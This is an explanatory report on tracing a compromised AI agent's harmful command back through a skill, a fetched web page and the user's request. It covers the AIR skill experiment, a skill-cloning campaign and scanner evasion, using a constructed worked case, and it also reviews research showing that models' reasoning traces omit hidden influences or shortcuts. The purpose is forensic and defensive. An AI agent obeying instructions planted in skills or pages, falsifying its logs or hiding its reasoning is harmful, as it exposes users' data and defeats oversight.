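# Tracing a compromised AI agent's action back to its causes: skill, fetched page, command and user

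## What has to be explained after an agent runs a harmful command?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and connects to tools, such as a shell, a browser or an email account. With these tools, it can run commands, change files, send messages and install programs on the computer where it works. When an agent does harm, for example by deleting data or sending a private file to a stranger, a security team has to work backwards from the damage to its cause.

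With ordinary software, that search usually ends at a flaw in the code or an intruder's login. An agent takes its instructions in plain language, and the sentence that set off a harmful command may have come from the user, an add-on the user installed weeks earlier, or a web page the user never saw. So investigators have to recover the text the model was given, find out who wrote it, and determine whether it contributed to the command.

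### How outside text reaches the model

*AgentLoupe* (2026), a paper on monitoring agents from within the operating system, describes the usual agent as a language model, a framework that executes tools, and a control loop that connects the two. A session starts when the user types a request, which the software sends to the model along with the standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a named tool with given arguments, such as the shell with a particular command. The software runs the tool, appends the output (the tool result) to the text, and sends the whole text back to the model. The loop stops when the model returns an answer without a tool call.

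A model's context is all the text it has available when it chooses its next step. The model's parameters stay the same between steps, so apart from some randomness in how it picks words, only the context varies. Any explanation of why an agent ran a particular command at a particular moment must therefore include what was in its context.

Much of that text comes from outside. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Its core is a text file, which the agent typically loads in full only when a request seems to call for it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released the format as an open standard, and OpenAI had already adopted it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic publishes Agent Skills as an open standard for AI platforms*. The same skill can therefore end up in agents from competing vendors. Agents run the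 scripts in skills "with high trust and minimal scrutiny", according to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026). Web pages enter through a fetch, a tool call that retrieves a page or file from an address and puts its text into the context.

A few turns into a session, the context may hold the user's request, a skill by an unknown author and a page from a third party's server in a single sequence. Labels mark which part is the user's message and which is a tool result, and developers train models to give those labels weight. This training only creates a tendency, and nothing in the loop itself prevents the model from following an instruction on a web page.

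Attackers exploit this through indirect prompt injection. They place instructions in content the agent will read, rather than sending them to the agent directly, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) lists this as one of the two most prevalent threats among the top ten agent risks identified by OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses. The other is memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false content in a store that the agent consults in later sessions.

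An untrusted source is any content in the agent's context that neither the user nor the operator (the organisation that deploys the agent) wrote or vouched for. A random web page qualifies. Skills are harder to classify, because a user who installs one has vouched for it in some sense, usually without reading it. According to The Hacker News (2026), a skill has roughly the same authority as a user's own prompt. What happens if a skill passes that authority on to a web page?

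### The AIR experiment

In the spring of 2026, Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo of the security firm AIR built a fake skill and put it into circulation as a test. They published their report, "The Story of Skills", on 22 June. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) later compared the report with the skill's traces on GitHub, where its file was still public in September.

AIR says the preparation took less than an hour. The skill, named brand-landingpage, offered to interview users about their brand and then generate a landing page with Stitch, a Google design tool. AIR submitted it to a GitHub repository that held 156 skills and had around 36,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity on the site. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and from then on it was listed under the repository's star count. The public registry entry, skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026), lists 2 May as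 the date the skill first appeared there. AIR also paid for an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

Hoppe looked for malicious code in the skill's file and found none. The skill's first phase sends the agent to an outside documentation page for the Stitch software kit, tells it to trust that page over what the model already knows, and has it handle the installation with as little user involvement as possible. These are all sensible instructions for a new kit that changes often, and Hoppe stresses that an honest author could have written the same file. The deception was in the link to the documentation page, which pointed to a domain that contained the product's name but belonged to AIR.

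At first the link led to the genuine Stitch documentation, so the security scanners that AIR tried, which examine only the submitted package, passed the skill. Once enough people had installed it, AIR replaced the linked page with one that told the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which says it counted roughly 26,000 agents this way. The Hacker News notes that a real attacker could have used the same access to read any files or enter any internal systems the agent could reach.

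AIR has a commercial interest in these results. AIR (2026) announced $50 million in funding on 1 September for a firewall for agents, and the company also offers a marketplace of pre-vetted add-ons. Both The Hacker News and The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* warn that only AIR's own statements support the figures for scale and its claim that it could have taken full control of every agent. The method is easier to verify, because anyone can read the file and see that it relies on a page its reviewers did not control.

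Criminals already use a similar trick. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that researchers at the security firm Zenity Labs found attackers cloning popular skills, leaving the copies harmless until they had gathered downloads, and then adding instructions to steal passwords and access keys. An investigator could expose that attack by comparing the installed skill with the copy that passed review. The same comparison would find no difference in the AIR case, because AIR changed the page and left its skill alone.

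### A worked case

The case below is constructed. It takes its mechanism from the AIR experiment; the company, the times and the identifiers are invented.

On 5 June 2026, an employee in a company's marketing department installs a skill for building landing pages. The skill links to an outside documentation page, which is genuine at the time, but the page's owner replaces it some days later. On 16 June, the employee asks the company's agent for a landing page for a product launch. The agent runs on the employee's laptop under the employee's account, and the company's settings let it install software without asking first. Five events follow within a minute.

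| Label | Time (16 June) | Identifier | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 10:02:11 | msg-0141 | The employee asks for a landing page |
| c1 | 10:02:19 | call-0142 | The agent loads the skill |
| c2 | 10:02:47 | call-0143 | The agent fetches the documentation page that the skill links to |
| c3 | 10:03:05 | call-0144 | The agent runs a shell command that downloads a script and starts it |
| e | 10:03:09 | conn-9027 | The script sends the employee's email address to an outside server |

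Here u is the user's request, c is a call the agent made, and e is the effect outside the company. The first four identifiers come from the agent's transcript, which stores a session's messages, tool calls and tool results in order. The last comes from the company's network log, which has its own numbering for connections and no field for agents. Once the script is running, it sends the message without the model, so no tool call corresponds to the step between c3 and e.

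### Why the alert arrives at the end of the chain

The security team starts with an alert rather than this table, and the alert will almost certainly concern c3 or e. Endpoint security software, which watches the processes, files and connections on a company's computers, may flag c3 because a shell downloaded and started an unknown program. A network monitor may flag e because a laptop contacted a server that nobody in the company has used before. Such tools have nothing to react to in the earlier events, because a typed request is not a security event, loading a skill amounts to reading a text file, and c2 looks like a visit to a documentation site.

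OpenAI (2026) describes the same limit in an account of how it runs Codex, its coding agent, inside the company. It writes that traditional security logs mostly record what happened, such as a process starting, a file changing or a program trying to open a connection. Defenders still have to work out why the agent acted and what the user wanted. OpenAI's own team starts with the endpoint alert, then checks the agent's logs for the original request, the approvals and the tool results. A company that keeps no such logs has only the alert. In the worked case the alert would be misleading, because the agent runs under the employee's account and the alert would name the employee as the person who ran the command.

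If the team has the transcript, it can see c3, the command that did the damage, but it also needs to trace what led to c3. The model produced c3 in the turn after c2, with the altered page in its context, and the page supplied the command's content. The agent fetched that page at c2 because the skill loaded at c1 gave it the address and ranked the page above the model's own knowledge. The agent loaded the skill because of u. Removing the script from the laptop deals with c3 but leaves the skill in place, so the next request for a landing page could start the same sequence again.

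Cai and colleagues call one of these earlier points the compromise entry point. It is the function call that first brings the malicious content into the application, identified by the call's name, program file and line number. Their main example is GPT-Researcher, an open-source application that researches a question and writes up the answer. A user reports that one of its write-ups contains false information while the others are fine. The analyst considers three explanations: the model made the information up, somebody had manipulated the web pages it read, or somebody had planted a false document in its knowledge base, the collection of files it consults. The log rules out the first two. It does not record which function call read the planted document, and the source code contains 1,895 calls that could have let in untrusted content. Using the log to narrow these down still leaves 1,518.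 The harm appears in the final text, but the entry point is an ordinary line of code that loads a file.

An analyst who knows the entry point and has its arguments in the log can identify the one poisoned file to delete from a collection of hundreds. If the log lacks those arguments, the analyst can at least show the developers which line to start recording.

In the worked case the entry point in this sense is c2, since the malicious text first came in with the fetched page. The tool that Cai and colleagues built would not find it, because their work covers only applications whose source code fixes the order of steps. It excludes agents like OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in which the model chooses the next step. The agent in the worked case also works this way. Its code doesn't specify that a skill load leads to a fetch or a fetch to a shell command, so the link between c2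 and c3 has to come from the contents of the context.

The harm can come much more than eighteen seconds after the decision. *AgentLoupe* describes an agent that writes a script and a system scheduler entry to disk, then exits. Later the scheduler starts the script, which opens a connection to the attacker. Investigators often trace a suspicious process through its parent, the process that started it, but here the parent is the scheduler, so the two files on disk are the only link back to the agent. Memory poisoning can make the delay longer still, since the planting and the harm usually happen in separate runs. An attacker who edits the knowledge base directly also leaves no trace of the planting in the application.

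### The questions an investigator must answer

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant, examined OpenClaw and organised the traces it leaves by the questions an investigator would ask. Five such questions apply when an agent has run a harmful command.

1. **What ran?** The answer includes the exact command at c3, the script it downloaded, and everything the script did. The message at e is one known effect, and the team cannot assume it is the only one. In the AIR experiment the script took an email address and stopped, but nothing about an alert at e would reveal that.

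2. **Which instruction led to it?** The request, the skill and the page were all in the context when the model produced c3. It is also possible that none of them was responsible, because models make mistakes unprompted: an agent may misremember the name of a package and install the wrong one. When OpenAI's team reviews an alert, it tries to separate expected behaviour and benign mistakes from activity that deserves escalation. The presence of a suspicious sentence in the context does not settle the matter, since the model might have done the same without it.

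3. **Which page or skill carried that instruction, and in which version?** Here the investigator needs the page as the server delivered it at 10:02:47 on 16 June. Opening the link a week later shows whatever the owner has put there since, which may once again be the genuine documentation. The skill needs the same care, given that the attackers in the Zenity campaign changed theirs after people had installed them.

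4. **Whose authority was used?** In the technical sense it was the employee's, because the agent acted with the permissions of that account. The settings matter as well. OpenAI's documentation for Codex distinguishes a sandbox, which limits what the agent is technically able to do, from an approval policy, which determines when it must ask the user first. In the worked case the settings required no question, so nobody approved c3 in particular. Whether the employee had authorised it is a separate issue. An authorised action is one that the user's request covers, wherever its details came from. A request for a landing page may well cover installing a design kit. It is hard to see how it covers sending the employee's address to a stranger. Hoppe takes the view that users give permission to run such code at the moment they install the skill, which is a fair description of how the software behaves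 and a doubtful one of what the employee agreed to.

5. **Who else was affected?** A colleague with the same skill who used it on 6 June, while the page was still genuine, is probably safe. One who used it on 16 June probably is not. Other skills may link to the same page, so a search for the skill's name alone would miss some victims.

A team rarely answers these questions in order. It usually starts with part of the answer to the first, but the fifth may be the most urgent, because the page could still be serving the altered text to other people's agents.

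An investigator's access also limits what they can establish. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) follows one incident through three investigations. The firm that deployed the system has partial ("grey-box") access, the model's provider has full ("white-box") access, and an outside regulator or response team can only observe the system externally ("black-box"). The three can reach different conclusions about the same event. The company in the worked case has grey-box access. It can read its own laptops, network logs and agent transcripts, but it cannot look inside the model, and the server that held the page belongs to the attacker.

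## What records does an agent leave, and do they show why it acted?

The security team in the worked case has the employee's laptop and may read everything on it. How much of the chain from u to e the team can recover depends on what the agent's software recorded and how long it kept those records, which varies considerably between products. OpenClaw is the best place to start, because Jan Gruber and Jan-Niclas Hilgert catalogued its files in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*.

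### What OpenClaw writes to disk

Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a virtual Linux machine. They set up the agent, sent it a text message, sent it a voice message, added a calendar event, and had it start a subagent (a helper that takes over part of a task), saving an image of the whole disk after each action. A program compared each image with the one before it and listed the files that had appeared, vanished, or changed their name, contents or timestamps. They had already read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it might store data. They filtered out the changes that Linux makes on its own and checked the remaining files against the messages they had sent.

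The result is a map from actions to files, which an examiner can apply to a seized disk without repeating the experiment. It covers one version of OpenClaw (2026.2.2-3) on one operating system and leaves out the computer's working memory and network traffic. OpenClaw's code changes quickly, so examiners should check the map against the installed version.

Nearly all of the agent's records are in a hidden folder called .openclaw in the user's home directory. The session transcript is the most informative file there and includes any reasoning text that the model's provider sent back. Gruber and Hilgert sort the transcript's contents and the other traces into five groups.

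| Group | Main traces in OpenClaw | What the team would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Reasoning text in the transcript, changes of model | What the model wrote before c3 |
| Identity and configuration | The settings file and its older backups, files describing the agent's persona, installed skills | Whether shell commands needed approval on 16 June |
| Knowledge | Long-term memory file, daily memory notes, user profile, a search index | Earlier notes that may have influenced c3 |
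| Communication | Messages, channel settings, attachments | The request u and who sent it |
| Actions | Tool calls and results, scheduled tasks, subagent records | c1, c2 and c3 |

The table does not include the effect e because OpenClaw's records of the shell command end with its output and exit code, and a script can send out an email address without printing anything.

To see whether the five groups suit other software, Gruber and Hilgert used them to sort the traces listed in two earlier studies, one of Microsoft's AutoGen framework and one of the ChatGPT phone app. Every trace fitted a group, but for AutoGen the groups for reasoning and for actions stayed empty. The earlier researchers had not looked for such traces, and AutoGen had been phasing out its runtime logging. An examiner who uses the groups as a checklist would at least notice the gap and ask whether the software had not logged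 the traces or nobody had looked for them.

### Following the identifiers back from a command

OpenClaw organises its records around a few identifiers. A session is a long-lived conversation, and an index file links its readable name to a sessionId, which is also the name of the transcript file. Each time the agent starts work on a message in the session, it begins a run with its own runId. Every tool call has an identifier, which the result repeats as toolCallId. Each line of the transcript has an id and a parentId, which points to the line it follows.

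Suppose the company's agent were OpenClaw. The endpoint alert gives the team a time and a command. The team can search the transcripts for that command to find the line with c3 and its identifier, call-0144. The line with the matching toolCallId holds the output and an error flag, and for shell commands it may also include the duration and exit code. OpenClaw's runtime log, a separate file, records the start and end of the same call with its runId and toolCallId. If the log has a call that the transcript lacks, somebody may have edited the transcript. The team can follow the parentId from c3 back to the result of c2, which contains the text of the altered page. They can then continue back through c1 to the employee's message.

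A parentId records only order. The identifiers show that the page was in the model's context when it produced c3, and which run both belong to, but they don't show whether the page influenced c3.

Two features of OpenClaw could mislead the team. First, the opening instruction in a subagent's transcript has the label "user", although the main agent wrote it. An investigator who trusts the label would wrongly conclude that the employee gave the order. The team can correct this by checking the main agent's transcript, which contains the call that started the subagent, and the subagent's entry in the session index, which may name the parent session. Second, depending on the model's provider, OpenClaw may hide reasoning and tool details from the chat window. The employee may have seen only a finished landing page, and could honestly report that the agent did nothing unusual.

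### What OpenClaw does not keep

The largest gap in the records is the context. OpenClaw assembles it afresh from standing instructions, memory files, skills and the conversation so far, and Gruber and Hilgert found that it does not save the assembled text. The session index may still hold a list of the available skills, with the path to each skill's file and the description the model received. Another report lists the tools and inserted files by name and length but leaves out the full tool descriptions, and the researchers found that this report is not reliably kept.

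The agent's own edits to its memory files appear in the transcript as tool calls, so an investigator can often rebuild an earlier version of a file. Edits the user made in a text editor do not appear there. In the worked case, the agent may instead have acted on a memory note from May telling it to run installation scripts without checking them, which would have been in the context at 10:03:05 alongside the page. If somebody has since changed the note, an investigator cannot tell from the transcript alone what it contained.

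Long sessions lose more information because the software replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary when it approaches the limit of what the model can take in. This is called compaction, and the transcript marks where it happened. After that point the model works from the summary, so a page it read in the morning may be available for an afternoon decision only as a sentence or two of paraphrase.

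The runtime logs are kept for the shortest time. OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours, and users can't change that period in the settings. The cleanup runs when the program starts or its logging settings change, so a responder who restarts the agent to see how it behaves may erase the logs of the incident. The team should copy the disk first.

When someone deletes a session, OpenClaw keeps the transcript's contents on disk. It removes the session from the index and renames the file, adding the word "deleted" and a timestamp. Gruber and Hilgert did not test how long any of these traces last in ordinary use.

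### What Claude Code records

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps a transcript on the user's machine and can also send a stream of events to a server the user's company chooses. The transcript records more than OpenClaw's. According to Anthropic, it includes anything that passes through a tool, and it can also include the standing instructions, tool definitions and instruction files sent to the model. By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days, so the one from 16 June would be due for deletion on 16 July, but the cleanup happens only when somebody next uses the program. Users can also turn transcripts off.

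The event stream is off until an administrator configures it. Each event then has a session identifier and a prompt identifier, and the prompt identifier ties everything the agent did to the message that set it going. A tool-call identifier links the decision to allow a call to the call's result and the transcript. Anthropic warns that the transcript's format changes between versions, so a script that matches events to the transcript may break after an update.

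There are events for loading a skill, for compaction, and for each decision to allow or refuse a tool call. The decision event shows whether the user approved that one call, the user had already approved all such calls, or the software decided without asking. For c3 it would show that the software decided, with the label "config". That label covers many rules and settings, and the event does not specify which one applied.

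By default, however, the events contain almost no content. In the worked case, the team would see that somebody submitted a prompt of a certain length, that a skill called "custom_skill" (a placeholder for the names of outside skills) became active, and that the agent then used its fetch tool and its shell. They would not see the page's address or the shell command. An administrator must turn on further options to record these, and another to record the text the fetch returned, which Claude Code cuts off at 60 kilobytes by default.

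Another Claude Code option saves the full text of every request to the model, except for the model's earlier reasoning, which Claude Code removes from the saved copy whatever the settings. An index links each reply in the transcript to the request that produced it. OpenClaw does not keep this record.

A settings file inside a project folder can turn off the export unless the company has locked that option centrally, though it cannot turn the export on or redirect it. An agent that opens a stranger's project could therefore stop exporting its records.

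### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Claude Code sends its events through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting logs and measurements from software. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* lists VS Code Copilot and OpenAI's Codex among the other coding assistants that can do the same. A company that runs several agents could then search all their records in one place, provided the agents use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are meant to standardize those names.

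For a tool call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the tool's name and the call's identifier. The arguments and result are recorded only if a user asks for them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's name and version and an identifier for the conversation. These fields would let the team place c1, c2 and c3 in one session. No tool-call field identifies the message or page that prompted the call, so the standard has no field for the link between c2 and c3.

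The conventions are also unfinished. In May 2026 the project moved them to their own repository, according to the catalogue entry for OpenTelemetry (2026). TrueFoundry (2026), an AI infrastructure vendor, reported that as of 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release. Field names can still change, so a company that keeps records for a year or more should note which version of the conventions they follow.

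### The least a company would have to keep

*Agent Incident Forensics*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, argues that investigators need the text as the model received it, after all trimming and summarising. The post offers no measurements, but its reasoning holds up, because rerunning the complete transcript of a compacted session gives the model text it did not have at the time. The post lists many fields to record, including safety filters and every sampling setting. The table below keeps only those the worked case needs and adds what the agent's software cannot supply.

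| Field | In the worked case | Question it serves | What else it may expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's message, sender and time | msg-0141, 10:02:11 | Whose authority? | Private or confidential requests |
| Session, run, call and parent identifiers | msg-0141 to call-0144 | All, by joining the rest | Working hours and habits |
| Skill text, its hash, its source and the installation date | Landing-page skill, 5 June | Which version? Who else? | Little |
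| Fetched address, time, returned text and its hash | Documentation page, 10:02:47 | Which version? Who else? | Browsing history |
| Full request to the model, with the model's version and settings | The text sent before c3 | Which instruction? | Everything in the session |
| Exact arguments and result of each call | Shell command at c3 | What ran? | Passwords in commands or output |
| Permission settings and how each decision came about | Allowed by settings, no question asked | Whose authority? | Little |
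| Process number, downloaded files, outgoing connections | The script and conn-9027 | What ran? | Other programs' activity |

A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the contents produces a different one. The team can compare hashes to check whether two laptops received the same page. The last row comes from endpoint and network tools. Claude Code can pass an identifier to the programs it starts so that they add their own records to the same trace, but the team can't rely on a malicious script to do this.

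The team needs these records in one searchable place so that it can find other victims without visiting each laptop. Records kept only on a laptop can also be altered. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's transcripts are unencrypted and that file permissions "are the only protection". The script at c3 ran under the employee's account, so it could have rewritten the transcript of its own arrival. *When the AI lies to its own logs* adds that if an agent can write to its own logs, an injected instruction can tell it to falsify them. Keeping a copy on another server that accepts new entries but no changes removes most of that risk, and some operators also chain entries together with hashes so that later edits can be detected.

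The full requests take up the most storage, because each one repeats the whole conversation so far. If every step adds *k* tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), the *i*-th request contains *ik* tokens, and *n* requests contain *kn*(*n*+1)/2 in total. A session of 100 steps with 2,000 tokens each has a transcript of 200,000 tokens, but its saved requests total 10.1 million. The company can avoid most of this repetition by storing each message once under its hash and keeping only a list of hashes for each request. Tianpan.co proposes storing prompts and large tool results this way. It also advises against keeping only a sample of sessions, since a customer may later complain about one that was discarded.

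The privacy problem is harder to solve with engineering. If a tool reads a file of passwords, the passwords go into the transcript in plain text. Anthropic says that turning on storage of full requests amounts to consenting to everything the other content options would reveal. OpenTelemetry tells toolmakers not to record instructions, inputs and outputs by default. For production systems that handle sensitive data, it recommends storing this content separately, with its own access rules.

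A sensible compromise is to keep the two kinds of data for different periods. Identifiers, hashes, addresses and permission decisions take little space and reveal comparatively little, so a company could keep them for a year. It could keep the full text for a shorter time and open it only for an investigation. Thirty days would be too short, because in the AIR experiment the report that exposed the skill came seven weeks after its first public listing. A company that looked for its first installation only after the report could have found the text already deleted.

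### Does the reasoning trace show the cause?

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before it acts, or the provider's summary of that text. For example, the trace just before c3 might read, in effect, "the documentation gives an installation script, so I will run it". That text may not be the agent's actual reason for running the script.

The team may not have the model's original reasoning, because OpenClaw saves whatever the provider returns. Gruber and Hilgert report that the providers of Claude and Gemini return summaries, together with an encrypted block that the customer cannot read. They found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash detailed and useful. Even so, details may be missing from a summary, either because the original reasoning omitted them or because the summary did.

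The other difficulty is that even a complete trace may omit what influenced the model. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, very probably because of the hint, they checked whether its trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1's in 39%. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long, careful explanation is not a sign that the trace is complete.

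A trace can also give a reason that played no part in the decision. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and argued for each answer. The reasoning cannot have produced both answers; more likely the model leaned towards "yes" and found reasons afterwards. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on. The test detects only flat contradictions, so the low rate for Claude is limited evidence that its stated reasons are faithful. In the Anthropic test, the same model left most of the hints out of its stated reasoning.

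Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse depending on how their developers train them. Google's October 2026 report, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly dropped by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. An outside investigator usually cannot tell whether a model's training included a similar penalty, and the trace would look normal.

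None of these experiments involved an agent obeying a malicious web page, so the percentages do not carry over to the worked case, but the two kinds of error do. If the trace before c3 never mentions the documentation page, that is only weak evidence that the page had no influence. If the trace does mention the page, the team has some evidence that the model treated the page's text as something to act on. The command itself is better evidence. If it contains a download address that appears nowhere in the context except on that page, the model almost certainly copied it from there. A trace might also give a true but irrelevant reason. For example, "The user needs the design kit" could explain why the agent installed something, but not why it ran this particular script.

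A trace is therefore most useful as a source of leads. If it mentioned "the saved note about installations", for example, the team would know to look for a memory file that nobody had considered, and could examine that file directly.

### Asking the agent afterwards

The employee or an investigator may ask the agent why it ran the command. The reply will usually be fluent, but it deserves less weight than the trace, which the model wrote before the action and which was part of the text from which it produced the command. To answer a later question, the model receives the conversation so far plus the question and writes a plausible continuation. It has no record of the computation that led to c3, so its answer is much like a guess from a colleague who has read the transcript.

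In 2025, Anthropic's interpretability researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 didn't match how it had done so. The model had estimated the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

In a security case, the agent's answer may be less reliable than a guess, because the altered page is still in the context and can influence the reply. The page's author could have included a line telling the agent to describe the installation as routine. If the session has been compacted, the model bases its explanation on a summary. If the company has changed models since June, the reply comes from a model that never ran the command.

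Questioning the agent in its original session also disturbs the evidence, because it adds lines to the transcript and may trigger compaction. The agent also still has a working shell in that session. The team should copy the files first and question a copy of the agent that has no tools. It can then check anything the agent mentions, such as a second address or a file the script left behind, and rely on those findings rather than on the agent's answer.

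## What did the skill and the web page say when the agent read them?

To learn what the agent read at c1 and c2, the security team needs the skill and the page as they were on 16 June, because today's copies may differ.

Up to three versions of each text matter: the one a marketplace or scanner reviewed, the one that existed when the employee installed the skill, and the one the agent read during the run. In the worked case, the skill's file was the same on all three occasions, but the page had changed by the time the agent read it. If the owner has since restored the page, an investigator who follows the link will find correct instructions for a design kit and may conclude that the agent made up the command at c3.

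*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the researchers behind the AIR experiment also scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822 of them, about one in eight, point to outside instructions that may change. The Hacker News notes that Anthropic's documentation warns about such skills.

### Which record of the text to trust

Several records may preserve the text as it was on 16 June. The table ranks them by how closely they match what the model received.

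| Source | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result in the transcript | The text that came back to the model at c2 | Parts of the page that the fetch tool dropped |
| Response captured by a network proxy | What the server sent to this laptop at that moment | Whether all of it reached the model |
| Local copy and its hash | What the file on the laptop contains now | Whether it changed after the run |
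| Repository and registry history | What the author had published by a given date | Which version this laptop had |
| Web archive | What the server sent to the archive on one date | What it sent to anyone else |

The page the proxy captured can differ considerably from the tool result. Fetch tools usually convert a page to plain text, and some shorten it or have a smaller model summarise it. If the proxy captured a hidden instruction that is missing from the tool result, the model probably never received it, and the team should look elsewhere for the cause of c3.

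A proxy is a server that a company's web traffic passes through. It can save the page only if the company has set it up to decrypt that traffic. Otherwise, it records little more than the web server's name, the time and the amount of data. If a proxy did save the page, the script at c3 largely could not reach that copy, though it could reach the transcript on the laptop.

For c1, the local copy is the skill's folder on the laptop. The skill file may have changed after the run, so the team should compare it with the text in the tool result. Comparing the text directly works better here than comparing hashes, because the software may add line numbers or leave out the file's header when it passes a skill to the model, and either would change the hash.

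Web archives come last because a server can send different pages to different visitors. It sees each visitor's network address and the name the visitor's software reports, so it can send the altered page to agents and the genuine one to an archive's crawler. So a genuine page archived on 16 June doesn't disprove that the agent received the malicious page in the transcript. A malicious page in the archive is much stronger evidence, because the owner had no reason to show it to a crawler unless everyone was getting it.

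The same applies to an investigator who opens the link. The team should use an isolated machine that the site's owner can't trace to the company, identify itself to the server as the agent did, and record the time and its network address. A single visit from an ordinary browser is weak evidence of what an agent would receive.

### Recovering a version history

Even as an outsider, Hoppe could read the brand-landingpage skill's file, the pull request (the proposal to add the skill) and its review. GitHub also keeps earlier committed versions of a file unless someone rewrites the history, so an investigator can hash each version and look for one that matches the copy on the laptop. A match shows which text the employee installed, even if the author has since changed the file.

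Registry records show that the skill's name does not identify a single text. ClawHub scanned a nearly identical skill by another publisher on 19 April 2026 (*Brand Frontend*, 2026). On 23 April, skills.sh first recorded brand-landingpage under a little-known account, where it gathered 64 installs. The copy in the popular repository appeared on 2 May, and its counter on skills.sh later reached 27,500. That is consistent with AIR's figure of about 26,000 agents, although the counter measures installs rather than agents or people.

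The setup instructions in Implexa's *Brand Landing Page Designer*, a mirror of the ClawHub skill, are almost identical to those in the GitHub file that Hoppe quotes. However, the documentation links go to different domains, neither of which is the address where Google runs Stitch. The mirrored copy also names the setting that holds the user's access key, while the GitHub copy has the agent take that name from the documentation, which gives the page's owner a little more control. None of these records shows who published the ClawHub copy or whether AIR was involved.

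The link inside the installed file matters more to the security team than the skill's name. If the team searched its network logs for the domain in the wrong copy of the skill, it would find nothing and might mistakenly conclude that no agent had fetched the page.

This history covers only c1. AIR kept the page on its own server, so the repository has no version of c2, and the registry records don't show when AIR replaced the page. A company that did not store the fetched text would have to rely on AIR's account.

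When the attacker changes the skill itself, as in the cloning campaign that TechRadar reported, the public record is far more useful. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* gives exact dates for changes to cloned skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. The clones first showed installs on 5 July 2026, when they were still identical to the originals. Malicious code entered another part of the attacker's repository on 6 July. On 11 July, a single commit added the same malicious setup file in seven locations. The file had agents download the password-stealing program.

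Someone who installed one of these skills on 8 July would have received harmless instructions, but installing or updating it on 12 July would have brought in harmful ones. The team therefore needs the dates of both the installation and the last update. In addition to commit dates, which a committer can set to anything, Zenity Labs used Internet Archive captures of the registry's rankings and a list of file hashes with the day it observed each one.

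### What a clean scan is worth

Many marketplaces show the result of a security scan next to each skill. On 23 April the scanner Gen Agent Trust Hub rated the first brand-landingpage listing safe, and its report on skills.sh described AIR's look-alike domain as "the vendor's domain". It rated the popular copy safe on 2 May. According to AIR, the linked page was still genuine, so a scanner that had read it would probably have passed the skill too. The April report is useful as evidence mainly because it quotes the link, which proves that the file pointed to AIR's domain on that date.

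In *The sorry state of skill distribution* (June 2026), the security firm Trail of Bits describes how it got malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners built into skills.sh.

Scanners also disagree. According to ClawHub, all 64 antivirus vendors on VirusTotal found nothing in its copy of the skill, while NVIDIA's tool flagged it for having the agent install software before the user agreed. The skill's wording does say that, but honest skills contain the same wording, so a warning proves little on its own either. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared what 49,943 OpenClaw skills declare with what they contain and found a mismatch in 80% of them. It traced 81.1% of the mismatches it classified to careless developers rather than attackers. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* describes the flagged skills as candidates for review,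 and its method never runs them.

### Detonation

Detonation means running a suspect skill in an isolated machine to watch what it does. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) recounts that researchers had tested tens of thousands of browser extensions in a similar way by 2014. Skills are harder to test because most of a skill is text, which has no effect until a model reads and follows it. Detonating a skill therefore requires a working agent as well as an isolated machine.

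*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, SkillDetonate, built at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. It has an ordinary agent carry out the skill in a sealed container, while a monitor in the operating system records the files the agent opens, the programs it starts and the servers it contacts. The verdict is based on those records, not on the agent's own opinion of the skill.

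Some skills write new instructions while they run, and a scanner that checks only the package misses them. SkillDetonate watches the skill's folder, and when a new instruction file appears, it feeds the text back into the same session so that the agent follows it as if it had come with the skill. When the researchers switched this feature off, detection of skills that unpack their instructions late fell from 95.3% to 30.0%.

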